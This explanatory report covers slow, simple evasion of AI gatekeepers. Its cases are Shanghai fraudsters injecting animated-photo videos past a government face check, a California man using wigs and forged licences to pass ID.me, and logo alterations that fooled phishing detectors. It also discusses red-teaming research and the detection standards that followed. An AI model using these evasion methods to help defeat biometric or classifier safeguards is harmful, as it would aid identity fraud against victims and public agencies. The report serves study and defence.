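# Slow, simple exploitation of AI gatekeepers: cases, missed signals and detection

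## How AI gatekeepers decide, and what counts as slow, simple exploitation

An AI gatekeeper is an automated system that admits or refuses a person, claim, file or request, relying at least partly on machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions). Government offices use such systems to check the identity of people applying for benefits. YouTube uses one to work out who owns the music in a video, streaming services use them to tell listeners from bots, and AI companies use them to decide which requests their models should refuse. There are usually far too many cases for staff to review each one, so most decisions stand without anyone seeing them.

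People with no special training have repeatedly got past several of these systems, for months or years. Slow exploitation here means repeated abuse of that kind, in which each act is small or ordinary enough to pass. Knowing how the system handles a single case helps explain how the abuse can go on for so long.

### From input to verdict

An AI gatekeeper turns the input (a selfie, an audio file, a typed request) into numbers. A trained model combines the numbers into a score, and a rule compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the case goes through. Some operators set two thresholds and send cases that score between them to a person.

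MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public register of attacks on AI systems, describes a commercial example, a detector of phishing pages (fake login pages built to steal passwords). Several image classifiers each check a page for a different feature, such as its resemblance to a known brand or its input forms. The detector combines their results into a "phishing score" and uses that score alone to decide whether to block the page.

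Where to put the threshold is a choice about which mistakes to make. Suppose that 1,000 honest people and 100 impostors apply for something, and that a face check scores each of them from 0 to 100 for how well a selfie matches the photo on a document. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Score needed to pass | Honest people refused (false rejections) | Impostors let in (false acceptances) |
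|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 of 1,000 | 45 of 100 |
| 60 | 10 of 1,000 | 20 of 100 |
| 80 | 60 of 1,000 | 5 of 100 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 keeps out 15 more impostors but turns away 50 more honest people. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some impostors score higher than some honest applicants with an old photo or a bad camera. Only a better model or extra evidence reduces both errors at once. The operator could also send everyone between 60 and 80 to a human reviewer, who would get 65 cases, 15 of them impostors, but would not see the five impostors who scored above 80.

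For this reason, a single accuracy figure is not very informative. Patrick Grother, who administered face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told GCN (2018), a magazine on government technology, that the standard way to report accuracy is to plot two error rates against each other. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven phishing detectors in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. One of them, PhishZoo, detected 78.25% of real phishing pages, which looks respectable on its own. But it also flagged 93.2% of the legitimate pages, and it still caught less phishing than a detector that blocked every page would have.

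### Faces, documents and recordings

"Face check" can refer to two different operations. A one-to-one comparison checks a face against the single document or record that the applicant says it matches. A one-to-many comparison checks it against everyone already enrolled, to find one person behind several identities. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) showed that one-to-one comparison is mathematically a one-to-many search with a single person enrolled. But the difference matters a lot for fraud, because a one-to-one comparison cannot reveal that the same face came in last week under another name, however good the model is.

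One-to-many comparison can reveal it, but every extra person enrolled adds another chance of an accidental resemblance. If any two strangers had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a search through five million faces would produce five wrong matches on average. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) therefore reports the error rates of such searches by both the number of people enrolled and the threshold. It also distinguishes "investigation", where the threshold is zero and the system returns the nearest candidates, however weak, for a person to judge, from "identification", where the threshold is above zero and the system returns only candidates who clear it.

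A false match also harms different people in the two settings. In a one-to-one comparison it lets an impostor in, while in a search for a known bad actor it means a false accusation, as Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) points out. So an operator who adds a one-to-many search to catch repeat fraudsters can't simply reuse the one-to-one threshold.

Many face checks include a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph or a mask. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*, part of its guidelines on verifying identity, calls this presentation attack detection. It lists fake video feeds as a separate threat with its own defences, including securing the connection between device and server and authenticating the camera.

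Someone who holds up a forged licence with their own photo on it can pass both the liveness check and the face match, because they are present and match the picture. That is presumably why NIST specifies comparison with *validated* evidence, meaning a document whose security features and personal details someone has already checked against a trustworthy source.

Content fingerprinting is the equivalent of face comparison for recordings. It reduces a song or video to a compact signature and searches for that signature among reference files supplied by rights holders.

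### The gate and the monitoring behind it

All of this describes the gate, which is the decision on a single case. Behind the gate there is usually some monitoring, which is the search for patterns across cases. Suppose a hundred benefit claims each have a plausible document and a matching selfie, but the payments all go to the same address. Each claim can pass the gate on its merits, and the address only becomes suspicious when somebody compares the claims. Connecting accounts or events through a shared device, face, image, address or bank account is called linking.

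Monitoring also relies on alert thresholds, the scores or counts above which a system flags a case for action. For example, a system might flag any phone with more than five accounts. Families share phones and students share addresses, so a low threshold flags more innocent cases than staff can handle, while a high one lets anyone patient enough to stay below it avoid being flagged.

NIST's guidelines also separate the two layers. Their listed defences against identity theft include face comparison and liveness checks, which examine the current applicant, and a separate analysis of transactions and behaviour for signs of malicious accounts.

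Even a good gate needs monitoring, mainly because its errors repeat. In the table above, a threshold of 80 lets in 5 impostors out of 100. This may mean that 95 kinds of disguise nearly always fail and five nearly always work, rather than that each attempt has a 5% chance of success. A person who stumbles on one of the five can keep using it day after day. A false acceptance rate measured on a varied set of test cases is therefore a poor guide to how often a single person will get in by repeating whatever worked.

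The operator may not find out about false acceptances either, because impostors who get accepted don't complain the way honest people who get refused do. To count false acceptances, an operator needs confirmed outcomes, meaning later knowledge of whether each accepted case was honest, and another department or company often holds this information. NIST notes that data on payment fraud could point to weaknesses in the identity check, and urges organisations to set up regular channels for passing it back. Without these channels, the time to detection, which runs from the first successful abuse to the moment the operator recognises the scheme, can be long.

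### Tests for "slow" and "simple"

An attack is easy to call slow or simple in hindsight, so both terms need criteria that can rule cases out.

Abuse counts as slow if it succeeded repeatedly over months or more and each act looked ordinary by the standards of the system that let it through, such as one claim, one driver account or one play of one song. A single theft that nobody noticed for a year doesn't qualify, and neither does one deepfake call that empties a company's account in an afternoon. An ordinary-looking act can still involve a large sum, as when a false invoice for a large amount looks like thousands of others in a city's tax system.

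A simple, or low-sophistication, attack requires no knowledge of the model's internals and no rare technical skill. It must also be affordable without the budget of a well-funded organisation. The best test is probably what the attacker had to know about the model. MITRE's register grades an attacker's access on a scale from full knowledge of the internals down to access only to the physical place where the system collects its data. A person who only uses the product like any other customer, and notices what gets accepted, is near the bottom of that scale.

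The fraudsters in Shanghai bought their phones and software ready-made, though somebody with real skill must have built them. The test for simplicity is how much skill it takes to use the tool, because that determines how many people could do the same. Automated schemes are harder to classify. Many people can write a basic script, so a scheme that needed one can still count as simple, provided nobody had to study the model.

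### What researchers study and what attackers do

Much academic work on attacking machine learning studies *adversarial examples* rather than slow, simple exploitation. Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) gives this as the usual meaning and notes that the most common definition comes from work on images. In the best-known version, the attacker computes a gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Many tiny changes, each in the direction that most increases the error, can change the model's decision while a human viewer sees no difference in the image.

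Computing the gradient directly requires access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access can send many queries and learn from the answers, or train a substitute model and hope that whatever fools it also fools the target. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies them by attacker knowledge, separating "white-box" evasion (with access to the internals) from "black-box" evasion (without it). Black-box evasion can still take a lot of work. When MITRE's testers tried to fool a commercial face identification service, they trained a substitute model, optimised a visual pattern against it, printed the pattern and placed it in front of the camera. The man who defrauded California's unemployment office used a much simpler method, disguising himself with wigs.

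Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Their team at Microsoft attacks the company's AI products, with permission, to find weaknesses. They report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. They also report that gradient-based methods are expensive and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. This is good evidence about what works but weaker evidence about what criminals choose, since the testers picked their own methods.

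Phishing is the best-documented area for that. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 "evasive" pages from the commercial detector described earlier. The tricks included cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. According to MITRE's entry on the same incident, the altered logos fooled the one model that looks for brand impersonation, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages. Accounts of the finding tend to leave out this detail.

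Ji and colleagues ran a larger study, testing detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages. The detectors performed 20.7% worse than on the curated data that researchers normally use. The team examined 6,000 failures by hand and found that many of the evasions were again simple, such as changing a logo's colours or removing it. But specially computed changes to logos could also make the logo-based detectors much less effective in tests, so academics have reason to worry about them.

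In the neighbouring field of network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and others for the absence of any concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade a detector. This should carry limited weight as evidence that criminals don't use computed inputs against gatekeepers, because a computed input that worked would be hard to recognise afterwards. The effort involved seems a stronger reason to doubt that they do, since someone who can get through by deleting a logo has little reason to compute anything.

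### MITRE's register and the choice of cases

MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It started ATLAS in 2020 as a catalogue of tactics and techniques used against AI systems, with countermeasures and case studies. According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), ATLAS now gets monthly updates, and readers can filter the techniques by maturity, from "feasible" through "demonstrated" to "realized".

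The July 2026 release has 68 case studies. MITRE classifies 50 as exercises, in which researchers or hired testers carried out the attack to show that it could work, and the other 18 as incidents. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which reviewed an earlier version of the register, objected that academics had staged some of the cases without malice, so it was unclear who would want to carry out such attacks in real life.

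Not all 18 incidents are crimes, either. One is a security hole at the face recognition company Clearview AI that outside researchers found. Another is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to be abusive in 2016. A third is a malware prototype whose trick for fooling AI detectors did not work when researchers tried it. Most of the rest do involve criminals or other hostile groups, but many concern stolen credentials, poisoned software packages or spying, and did not involve a gatekeeper's judgement. In one of these, intruders slowly exploited exposed computing clusters over at least seven months, but the software on the clusters had no authentication, so they did not have to get past a gatekeeper.

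That leaves two long-running identity frauds, one in Shanghai and one in California. The California case is the only one of the 18 incidents for which MITRE reports a prison sentence. The register has no entry for the driver accounts opened with stolen identities, the false ownership claims on YouTube or the automated plays of AI-made songs. This is probably because ATLAS grew out of cybersecurity, while police and prosecutors file such cases under fraud. The register's size is therefore a poor guide to how common slow exploitation is.

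The cases in the following sections come partly from the register and partly from elsewhere, and each meets three conditions. The scheme would have failed or earned far less without a machine's approval, the abuse lasted months or more, and court records or other strong sources document it. The sourcing of MITRE's entries varies a good deal. The entry on California cites the US Justice Department's announcements of the indictment and the sentence, while the one on Shanghai cites a single newspaper article.

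In court records, an indictment contains allegations, a guilty plea is an admission, and a conviction at trial means that prosecutors proved their case. Sums of money also need care, because the face value of false invoices, the total that a fraudster claimed and the amount that a victim lost can differ enormously, and headlines tend to use the largest figure.

Requiring strong sources skews the selection towards schemes that somebody eventually caught, in countries that publish their court papers, and probably towards the greedier of those schemes. A fraudster who took a little and stopped after two years would not appear in these records.

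## False tax invoices issued past a face check in Shanghai, from 2018

In January 2021, prosecutors in Hongkou, a district of Shanghai, announced on WeChat that they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, over a false-invoice scheme that had been running since 2018. The state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph then published a longer report. English-language accounts of the case rely largely on the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which summarizes both the notice and the report.

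A Chinese tax invoice, or *fapiao*, is more like an official receipt than a bill. A company issues it through the tax authority's system to record a sale, and the buyer can use it to support a claim for a deduction. The authorities use these documents to track payments and catch evasion, so each company that issues them needs to be tied to a real, identifiable person. The face check on the government's identity platform was presumably meant to ensure this. It should have confirmed that the person named in the application was in front of the phone at the time.

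The group bought high-definition photos and personal details of strangers on an online black market. They animated the photos so that the faces nodded, shook their heads, blinked and opened their mouths, as many liveness checks require. A specially prepared phone sent the video to the platform in place of a live picture. "The system accepted that I was in front of the camera," one suspect told Xinhua. After passing the check, the group's shell company could issue invoices to its clients.

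### How the case came to light

The face-check fraud seems to have been discovered later, through the false invoices, rather than by the face check itself. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper report, covers a press conference at which the Hongkou prosecutors described what is almost certainly the same case, without naming Wu or Zhou. According to the report, the face-check fraud came to light during a very large false-invoice case. The prosecutors did not explain what had first made the invoices look suspicious.

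According to the same report, the people who made the videos enabled the invoice sellers, and had used the same method to help others pass the checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. Wu and Zhou may therefore have been, at least in part, suppliers to fraudsters rather than just invoice sellers.

According to 袁, those involved were ultimately criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information, an offence that concerns the photos and identity data, not the tax. The start date and the value of the invoices come from the prosecutors, and the description of the method includes a suspect's admission.

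The scheme lasted long enough to count as slow, but the exact time to detection is uncertain. It began sometime in 2018 and had ended in a prosecution by January 2021, so detection took three years at most. One trade publication gives "less than two years".

The Shanghai scheme was also simple in the sense used here, because the skill was for sale. 新华视点's *一段段逼真的视频竟是伪造的……* (2022), an investigation by the news agency Xinhua, describes a gang that police in Hefei broke up in April 2021. Its members turned still photos into videos of moving faces for customers who wanted to register phone cards in other people's names. One suspect said the videos were so easy to make that they sold for only 2 to 10 yuan each, or roughly $0.30 to $1.50. Police found more than ten gigabytes of face data on the gang's computers, sorted into sets that paired a selfie with photos of the same person's identity card.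 Resellers had already passed these sets around many times. Hefei is a separate case, but it suggests that the Shanghai group used an established market and invented little.

### The 500 million yuan

Prosecutors put the value of the false invoices at 500 million yuan, about $76 million at the time. That figure is the total of the sales claimed on the invoices, not the group's earnings.

Retellings often mistake the total for money the pair collected. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that they allegedly netted the whole sum, and MITRE's entry on the case makes the same mistake. The English word "invoice" may cause the confusion, because someone who reads that a shell company sent false invoices to its clients will naturally assume the clients paid them. These clients presumably knew that no sale had taken place and wanted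 the invoices themselves.

*Chinese Police Crack Country's First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking* (Chen, 2023) describes how false invoices were traded in a separate and much larger case, where a gang sold them to oil firms to help them claim back value-added tax (VAT). Buyers in this market pay for an invoice to save some tax, so its price can only be a fraction of the amount printed on it.

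The only published indication of how much the Shanghai group made is the South China Morning Post's phrase "millions of yuan". If that means between two and ten million, the group made between 0.4% and 2% of the invoices' face value. This would fit a business that charged a small commission on each invoice, but the phrase is too vague to support a firmer conclusion.

No figure for the tax loss seems to exist. 袁 identifies the documents as *ordinary* VAT invoices, which generally do not entitle the buyer to reclaim VAT. A company can still use them to inflate its expenses and reduce its taxable profit. China's standard tax rate on company profits is 25%, so if every buyer had deducted the full face value at that rate without being caught, the state would have lost 125 million yuan in profits tax. That is a rough ceiling on one kind of loss, and the true amount could be far lower, since some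 buyers may never have used their invoices or may have had no taxable profit.

### Why the check passed a recording

The face comparison probably worked as designed. The video showed the person on the identity record, so it matched, and a stricter threshold would have made little difference because a sharp picture of the right person scores well. The failure was in the liveness check, which found signs of life in the video but did not establish that the video had come from a camera.

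Liveness checks developed largely in response to a different trick, in which someone holds a photograph, a screen or a mask up to the camera. The camera records the glare on the screen, the edge of the paper or the odd texture of the mask, and a detector can learn to recognise these traces. A substituted feed has none of them, because the software receives a clean file in place of the camera's output.

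CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European standards body, distinguishes two types of attack. In a Type 1 or presentation attack, somebody presents something to the capture device. In a Type 2 or injection attack, the attacker replaces the sample after capture but before the system extracts the features it will compare. The main international test standards for liveness, the ISO/IEC 30107 series, cover only Type 1, so a product could pass those tests without anyone having tried an injection attack like the Shanghai group's.

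Better defences against images shown to the camera may even have encouraged substitution. Kévin Carta, who directs the testing company CLR Labs, said in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that good liveness systems easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to go around the camera. His company sells tests for such attacks, so he has an interest in the point, but his reasoning is sound regardless of who makes it.

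### Nanjing, Changsha and a vendor's exercise

Forged face videos have continued to pass face checks in China, though the known thefts are small. In October 2024 a court in Nanjing sentenced a man surnamed Fu to four and a half years in prison for infringing personal information and credit card fraud. The AI Incident Database's *Purported Face‑Swap Technology Reportedly Used to Circumvent Financial Platform's Facial Recognition Security* notes that the case only reached the press in July 2025, which is why some accounts date it to that year.

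Fu had bought more than 1.95 million pieces of personal information and used face-swapping software to enter the payment accounts of 23 people. He changed the password and linked phone number on five of the accounts and spent money from one. Sina's *A man bought 1.95 million pieces of personal information* (2025) reports that he stole 15,996 yuan (about $2,200) and spent it on two mobile phones. The court also ordered him to pay the same amount in public-interest damages, delete the data and apologise in the national media.

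CCTV's *Can "AI face-changing" bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025) reports that Fu tried several payment platforms and got into only one. A prosecutor, Xu Jia, attributed this to stricter risk controls at the others. That platform let anyone who passed the face check change the account password without a second proof of identity, and Xu thought requiring one would have stopped Fu. The platform fixed the problem after prosecutors sent it a warning letter. It isn't clear from the coverage whether Fu showed his videos to a camera or substituted them for its feed, so the case is better evidence about relying on a face alone than about injection.

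In the same programme, someone who works in AI security said that the best technology detects more than 95% of such fakes. This is an industry claim, given without a false rejection rate. Even if the figure is right, a platform that allows unlimited retries loses much of the benefit of a good detector. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average, and the videos would cost between 40 and 200 yuan in total at the Hefei gang's prices.

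A more recent case, in which the thefts went on for four months, comes closer to slow exploitation. In August 2026 Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reported that a court in Changsha had jailed a university student for using forged face videos to take more than 50,000 yuan from other people's bank cards. The student was also surnamed Wu but had no connection with the Shanghai case.

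These sums are far smaller than even the lower guesses at the Shanghai takings. One likely reason is that people complain when money goes missing from their bank accounts. A false invoice harms the tax authority, which may not notice for years, and the person whose face was used to open the account has no reason to check.

In December 2025 MITRE added a related exercise to its register. iProov (2025), a British company that sells face verification, reported that its own testers had used a deepfake video to get past the liveness check in a financial services app and register under a fictitious identity. Because iProov chose the target, ran the test and wrote it up, the entry is better read as a vendor's demonstration that MITRE accepted than as the "independent, third-party validation" the company called it. iProov also argues that "active" liveness checks, which ask the user to move, are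 particularly vulnerable, and urges buyers to choose vendors tested against the CEN specification. Both points may well be correct, and the Shanghai case supports the first, but iProov stands to gain from them.

### What the standards now ask for

CEN published its specification in November 2024, about six years after the Shanghai scheme began. It noted that no national or international standard for injection attacks existed yet.

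The specification sets out how a laboratory should test a system. It separates defences against the method of substitution, such as detecting that something has replaced the camera's output, from defences against the substituted material, such as spotting a deepfake. The Shanghai platform evidently lacked an effective defence of either kind. Testers must also check that the system still accepts legitimate users. They rate each attack by factors including the time, expertise, equipment and product knowledge it requires.

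But the specification does not cover testing against masks and screens, so a buyer needs separate evidence for those. It also does not evaluate cryptographic hardware, such as the tamper-resistant chips that might help to prove where a video came from. CEN approved it only for provisional use, initially for three years, with a review after two to consider making it a full European Standard. SIS already sells a newer edition in Sweden, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). An international counterpart, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), was at its first working draft in April 2025.

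A specification like this isn't binding until a regulator or customer asks for it. *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reports that qualified trust service providers in the European Union, which supply legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services, have until the end of 2026 to meet testing rules from ETSI, another European standards body. The rules cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of the face comparison.

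In the United States, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require every online step of an identity check to use an authenticated, protected channel. This stops outsiders from tampering with the video between the phone and the server. It would not have been enough in Shanghai, where the attackers controlled the phone and made the swap before the video reached any such channel. An explanatory part of the guidelines also suggests combining active checks with passive ones, which examine the image without asking the user to do anything, and analysing incoming video for signs of forgery.

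Services that want certification must now have some protection against injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that NIST's revised guidelines introduced requirements for detecting these attacks, and that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the guidelines, has published matching criteria. iProov (2025), a vendor whose product the rules help to sell, interprets them as requiring services at the middle of NIST's three assurance levels to analyse submitted media for traces of AI generation when they check people remotely without a live session.

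NIST also tells operators to monitor how well their fraud checks perform, and recommends periodic independent testing and "device fingerprinting", which identifies a phone or computer by its hardware and software characteristics. Fingerprinting can expose repeated enrolments from the same device, even when every video is flawless. It is not publicly known whether the Shanghai platform tracked devices.

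## One man's false unemployment claims in California, 2020 to 2021

Eric Jaklitsch, of Elizabeth, New Jersey, took selfies in a curly wig and submitted them with forged driving licences that combined his photograph with other people's names. Unlike the Shanghai group, he did not need to replace a camera feed. California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's unemployment benefits, paid many of the claims he made this way.

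The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* (May 2023) gives the final figures. Between October 2020 and December 2021, Jaklitsch filed at least 180 false claims using names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web. He sought more than $7.5 million, and EDD and the federal government lost at least $3.4 million. EDD approved dozens of the claims, Bank of America mailed debit cards loaded with the benefits, and Jaklitsch withdrew the money at cash machines.

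Jaklitsch pleaded guilty, and a federal court in Sacramento sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison. The sentence also covers a separate fraud from July and August 2020, in which he or his accomplices obtained over $1.2 million in pandemic loans in the names of businesses that had not authorised the applications. He withdrew more than $777,000 of that money in cash. The loans required little documentation and did not involve California's identity checks.

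Many of the unemployment claims were for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a federal programme for self-employed people and others not covered by regular unemployment insurance. EDD normally checks claims against wage records, but self-employed people often have none, so the programme let applicants certify their own past earnings. Preventing fraud therefore relied heavily on verifying applicants' identities. California EDD's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Report* (2021) identified about $10.5 billion of the programme's $43 billion in 2020 payments as fraud, or 24%, compared with less than 1% for regular unemployment insurance.

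### Why early reports gave smaller figures

Most of the news coverage dates from early 2022, when investigators had attributed fewer claims to Jaklitsch.

| | Criminal complaint, December 2021 | Sentencing, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | At least 78 | At least 180 |
| Amount sought | Over $2.5 million | Over $7.5 million |
| Actual loss | Over $900,000 | At least $3.4 million |

The smaller figures come from a Labor Department agent's affidavit, which the Sacramento Bee's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* (2022) quotes. The agent based the loss "to date" on 78 claims, of which EDD had paid about 68. Investigators must have linked at least a hundred more claims to Jaklitsch before the sentencing, but the Justice Department did not explain how in its announcement.

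By then the lower loss figure had appeared in headlines such as The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K* (2022). Some accounts also confuse the amount sought with the amount paid. The specialist blog Frank on Fraud gives his takings as more than $2.5 million in one paragraph and $900,000 in another.

### How many claims ID.me checked

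EDD relied on ID.me, a private company in Virginia, to verify claimants' identities online. The Justice Department's announcement of the guilty plea says this arrangement began in October 2021, but its announcement of the sentence says October 2020. If the later date were right, ID.me could have checked claims only from the last three months of the fifteen-month scheme.

The earlier date is correct. California EDD's *EDD Update* (2020), a presentation to state legislators, records that ID.me went live on October 5, 2020, after a trial launch. It also records that 64,950 people verified their identities through ID.me in the first six days of that month. The year in the plea announcement is presumably a typing error.

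ID.me was therefore in place for essentially the whole scheme. The company may not have passed all 180 claims, since people could also apply on paper or by phone and EDD did not approve every claim. The best-supported count of claims it passed is the 68 or so in the complaint. Investigators wrote that EDD had approved these "based in part on the ID verification from ID.me", according to The Washington Post's *ID.me accepted false drivers licenses and faked face scans*.

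Jaklitsch averaged 12 claims a month over the fifteen months. EDD processed 20 million initial claims in 2020, nearly 1.7 million a month, so at that rate he would have filed about one claim in 140,000. His share was probably larger in 2021, as the initial surge passed. He filed at an uneven pace, with one claim on a day in December 2020 and four more the next day, according to Frank on Fraud's summary of the complaint.

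Even five claims in two days would have been hard to notice by volume alone. According to Route Fifty's *California installs for unemployment identity verification* (2020), EDD received about 60,000 electronic claims a day in late August 2020 and sent 40% of them, about 24,000, to staff for manual processing. The department had capacity for around 3,600 a day. Automated verification was supposed to close most of that gap.

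### What each check could establish

ID.me asked applicants for much more than the states had before. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2021), ID.me requested personal details, images of a driving licence or other government document, copies of bills and details of the applicant's mobile phone service. Applicants also took a selfie, and some then had to join a video call.

The personal data could show that a real person had that name, birth date and Social Security number, but not that this person was the one applying, because criminals trade such details in bulk. ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, criticized competitors that rely on such data for the same reason.

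A phone account is slightly better evidence, since the applicant has to control the phone. But ID.me later said that Jaklitsch had registered more than 300 devices and phone numbers in other people's names. Frank on Fraud reports that he used the same phone numbers across applications. Both may be true if he had many numbers and reused some.

The document check could show that an image looked like a licence and that its text matched the application. Only a comparison with the state's records could confirm that the state had issued the licence with that photograph. ID.me declined to tell the Post how the forgeries got through. Frank on Fraud called them obvious fakes, though they may have been easier to recognise once investigators had laid them side by side.

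The selfie match was a one-to-one comparison, so it could establish only that the man in front of the camera was the man pictured on the licence. Because he was, a more accurate algorithm would also have accepted him.

On a video call, an ID.me employee, whom the company called a "trusted referee", could have noticed the wig or a face that did not fit the age or sex on the application. According to the affidavit, Jaklitsch presented himself the same way whoever the victim was. But ID.me required a call only when an applicant lacked some of the evidence or something raised a fraud flag, and it told KrebsOnSecurity that about eight users passed automatically for each one who needed a call. Public accounts of the case do not show whether any of Jaklitsch's applications led to a call.

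ID.me was also short of human reviewers throughout 2021, according to reporting by The Verge quoted in Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI*. More reviewers might have caught individual forgeries, but a reviewer who saw one of these applications would not necessarily have known about the others. When Jaklitsch began, ID.me did not compare new applicants' faces with those of earlier applicants.

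### How ID.me found him

ID.me eventually identified Jaklitsch through an internal investigation and referred the case to federal law enforcement, according to the Justice Department. The Bee, citing court papers, reports that the federal investigation began in December 2020, after ID.me had identified him as the filer of 78 claims. The count must have reached 78 later, because Frank on Fraud reports that one of the claims in the complaint was filed in January 2021.

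If ID.me did notice Jaklitsch in December 2020, detection took no more than about three months, much less time than the scheme lasted. The authorities arrested him in December 2021, and the Justice Department says he filed claims until that month. It isn't clear how many he filed after ID.me noticed him, or what the company and EDD did to stop new ones. The case is therefore a weak example of slow detection, though it may be a better one of slow response.

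Investigators then found evidence that did not depend on face recognition. A postal carrier told agents about mail for several other people at Jaklitsch's flat, and bank records showed that at least 18 EDD debit cards in nine names had gone there. By early October 2020, EDD and Bank of America had already suspended about 693,000 claims because of shared addresses and other signs of fraud. Jaklitsch's cards may have arrived after those suspensions or been too few to stand out.

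### The undisclosed face search

ID.me also built Duplicate Face Detection, a one-to-many comparison of applicants' selfies. According to CyberScoop's *Documents shed light on ID.me's messaging to states*, the company told state agencies in November 2020 that it was considering such a search and began using one in February 2021.

So if ID.me had identified Jaklitsch by December, this system can't have been what first exposed him. That fits what a company spokesman told the Post, that ID.me began saving selfies in a database after the case was investigated. If he did keep filing through ID.me after February 2021, the new search could have recognised him, but no public account shows whether it did.

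That same February, Hall told KrebsOnSecurity that the service could not stop every false claim but could limit each scammer to one. This reasonably described the purpose of the new search, but ID.me had already referred a man who had passed its checks many times.

In public, ID.me continued to describe only one-to-one matching. In July 2021, it sent state agencies talking points for answering reporters' questions about face matching and privacy (ID.me, 2021). CyberScoop found that material sent to the states called it "deeply irresponsible" for the media to conflate one-to-one and one-to-many matching, but did not mention that ID.me had been using both for months. Oregon's employment department had understood from its conversations with ID.me that the company did no one-to-many matching.

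The position became untenable in January 2022, when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, was planning to require ID.me for some online services. In a press release, the company said it did not use one-to-many face recognition, which it called "more complex and problematic". CyberScoop obtained a message in which an engineer warned colleagues that they could not "keep doing one thing and saying another" (*ID.me CEO backtracks on claims company doesn't use powerful facial recognition tech*). On January 26, Hall acknowledged the one-to-many search and apologised for describing the system as purely one-to-one (Axios, *ID.me CEO apologizes for misstatements on IRS facial recognition*, 2022).

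Hall used the Jaklitsch case to defend the practice. He argued that when a criminal has a victim's data, a phone in the victim's name and a matching photo document, only the selfie can protect the victim. Without it, he wrote, the government would have lost at least $900,000 "without recourse". But the government had lost that money, and the final figure was almost four times as high. The selfies were useful because they left a record of the same face on dozens of applications. That record is a good reason to compare selfies with each other, but the case also shows that the check ID.me had been advertising could not prevent the fraud on its own.

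ID.me told CyberScoop that the search had covered 20.9 million accounts by late January 2022 and would have flagged an average of 8 in every 10,000 verification attempts for review. With one attempt per account, that would be roughly 16,700 flags. The company did not report how many of the flagged people were fraudsters and how many only resembled someone else, so these figures are not enough to judge the system.

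### Objections to the search

The ACLU's *Three Key Problems with the Government's Use of a Flawed Facial Recognition* warned that looking for duplicates among millions of photos would greatly increase the number of errors. The civil liberties group also asked whether ID.me kept an internal ban list. Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, wanted to know how someone might end up on such a list and what they could do about it.

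The errors may also affect some groups more than others. In a letter to Hall, the House Oversight Committee (2022) cited federal research in which the worst-performing algorithms misidentified African American and Asian women up to 100 times as often as white men. ID.me maintained that its technology performed equally well for all groups, but it had not opened its systems to public auditing, so outsiders could not check this claim.

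ID.me replied that the search did not block legitimate users. Gizmodo reported that people the search flagged went to a video call instead. ID.me's reply is fair if the call takes a few minutes, but during much of 2021 it could take most of a day.

Linking accounts by something other than a face raises similar problems. According to the Post, ID.me told Oregon officials in a memo that data analysis could help show whether an internet address shared by several verified accounts belonged to a homeless shelter or a crime ring. Olga Akselrod, a lawyer at the ACLU, pointed out that families, users of public computers and people who can't afford their own device also share addresses.

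### Honest claimants who waited or gave up

ID.me told congressional investigators that 10 to 15% of users could not verify their identities automatically and had to speak to its staff. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, reports that in April 2021 the average wait for a video call was four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states for which the company checked unemployment claims, including California. In North Dakota it was nearly ten hours. ID.me had also removed the option to book an appointment because it was "hindering efficiency".

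New Jersey's average wait was six minutes. The subcommittee noted that the state had hired another company to verify people in person, and took the short wait as evidence for offering an alternative to the online check. One state's result can't prove the case for an alternative, but the difference in waits is very large.

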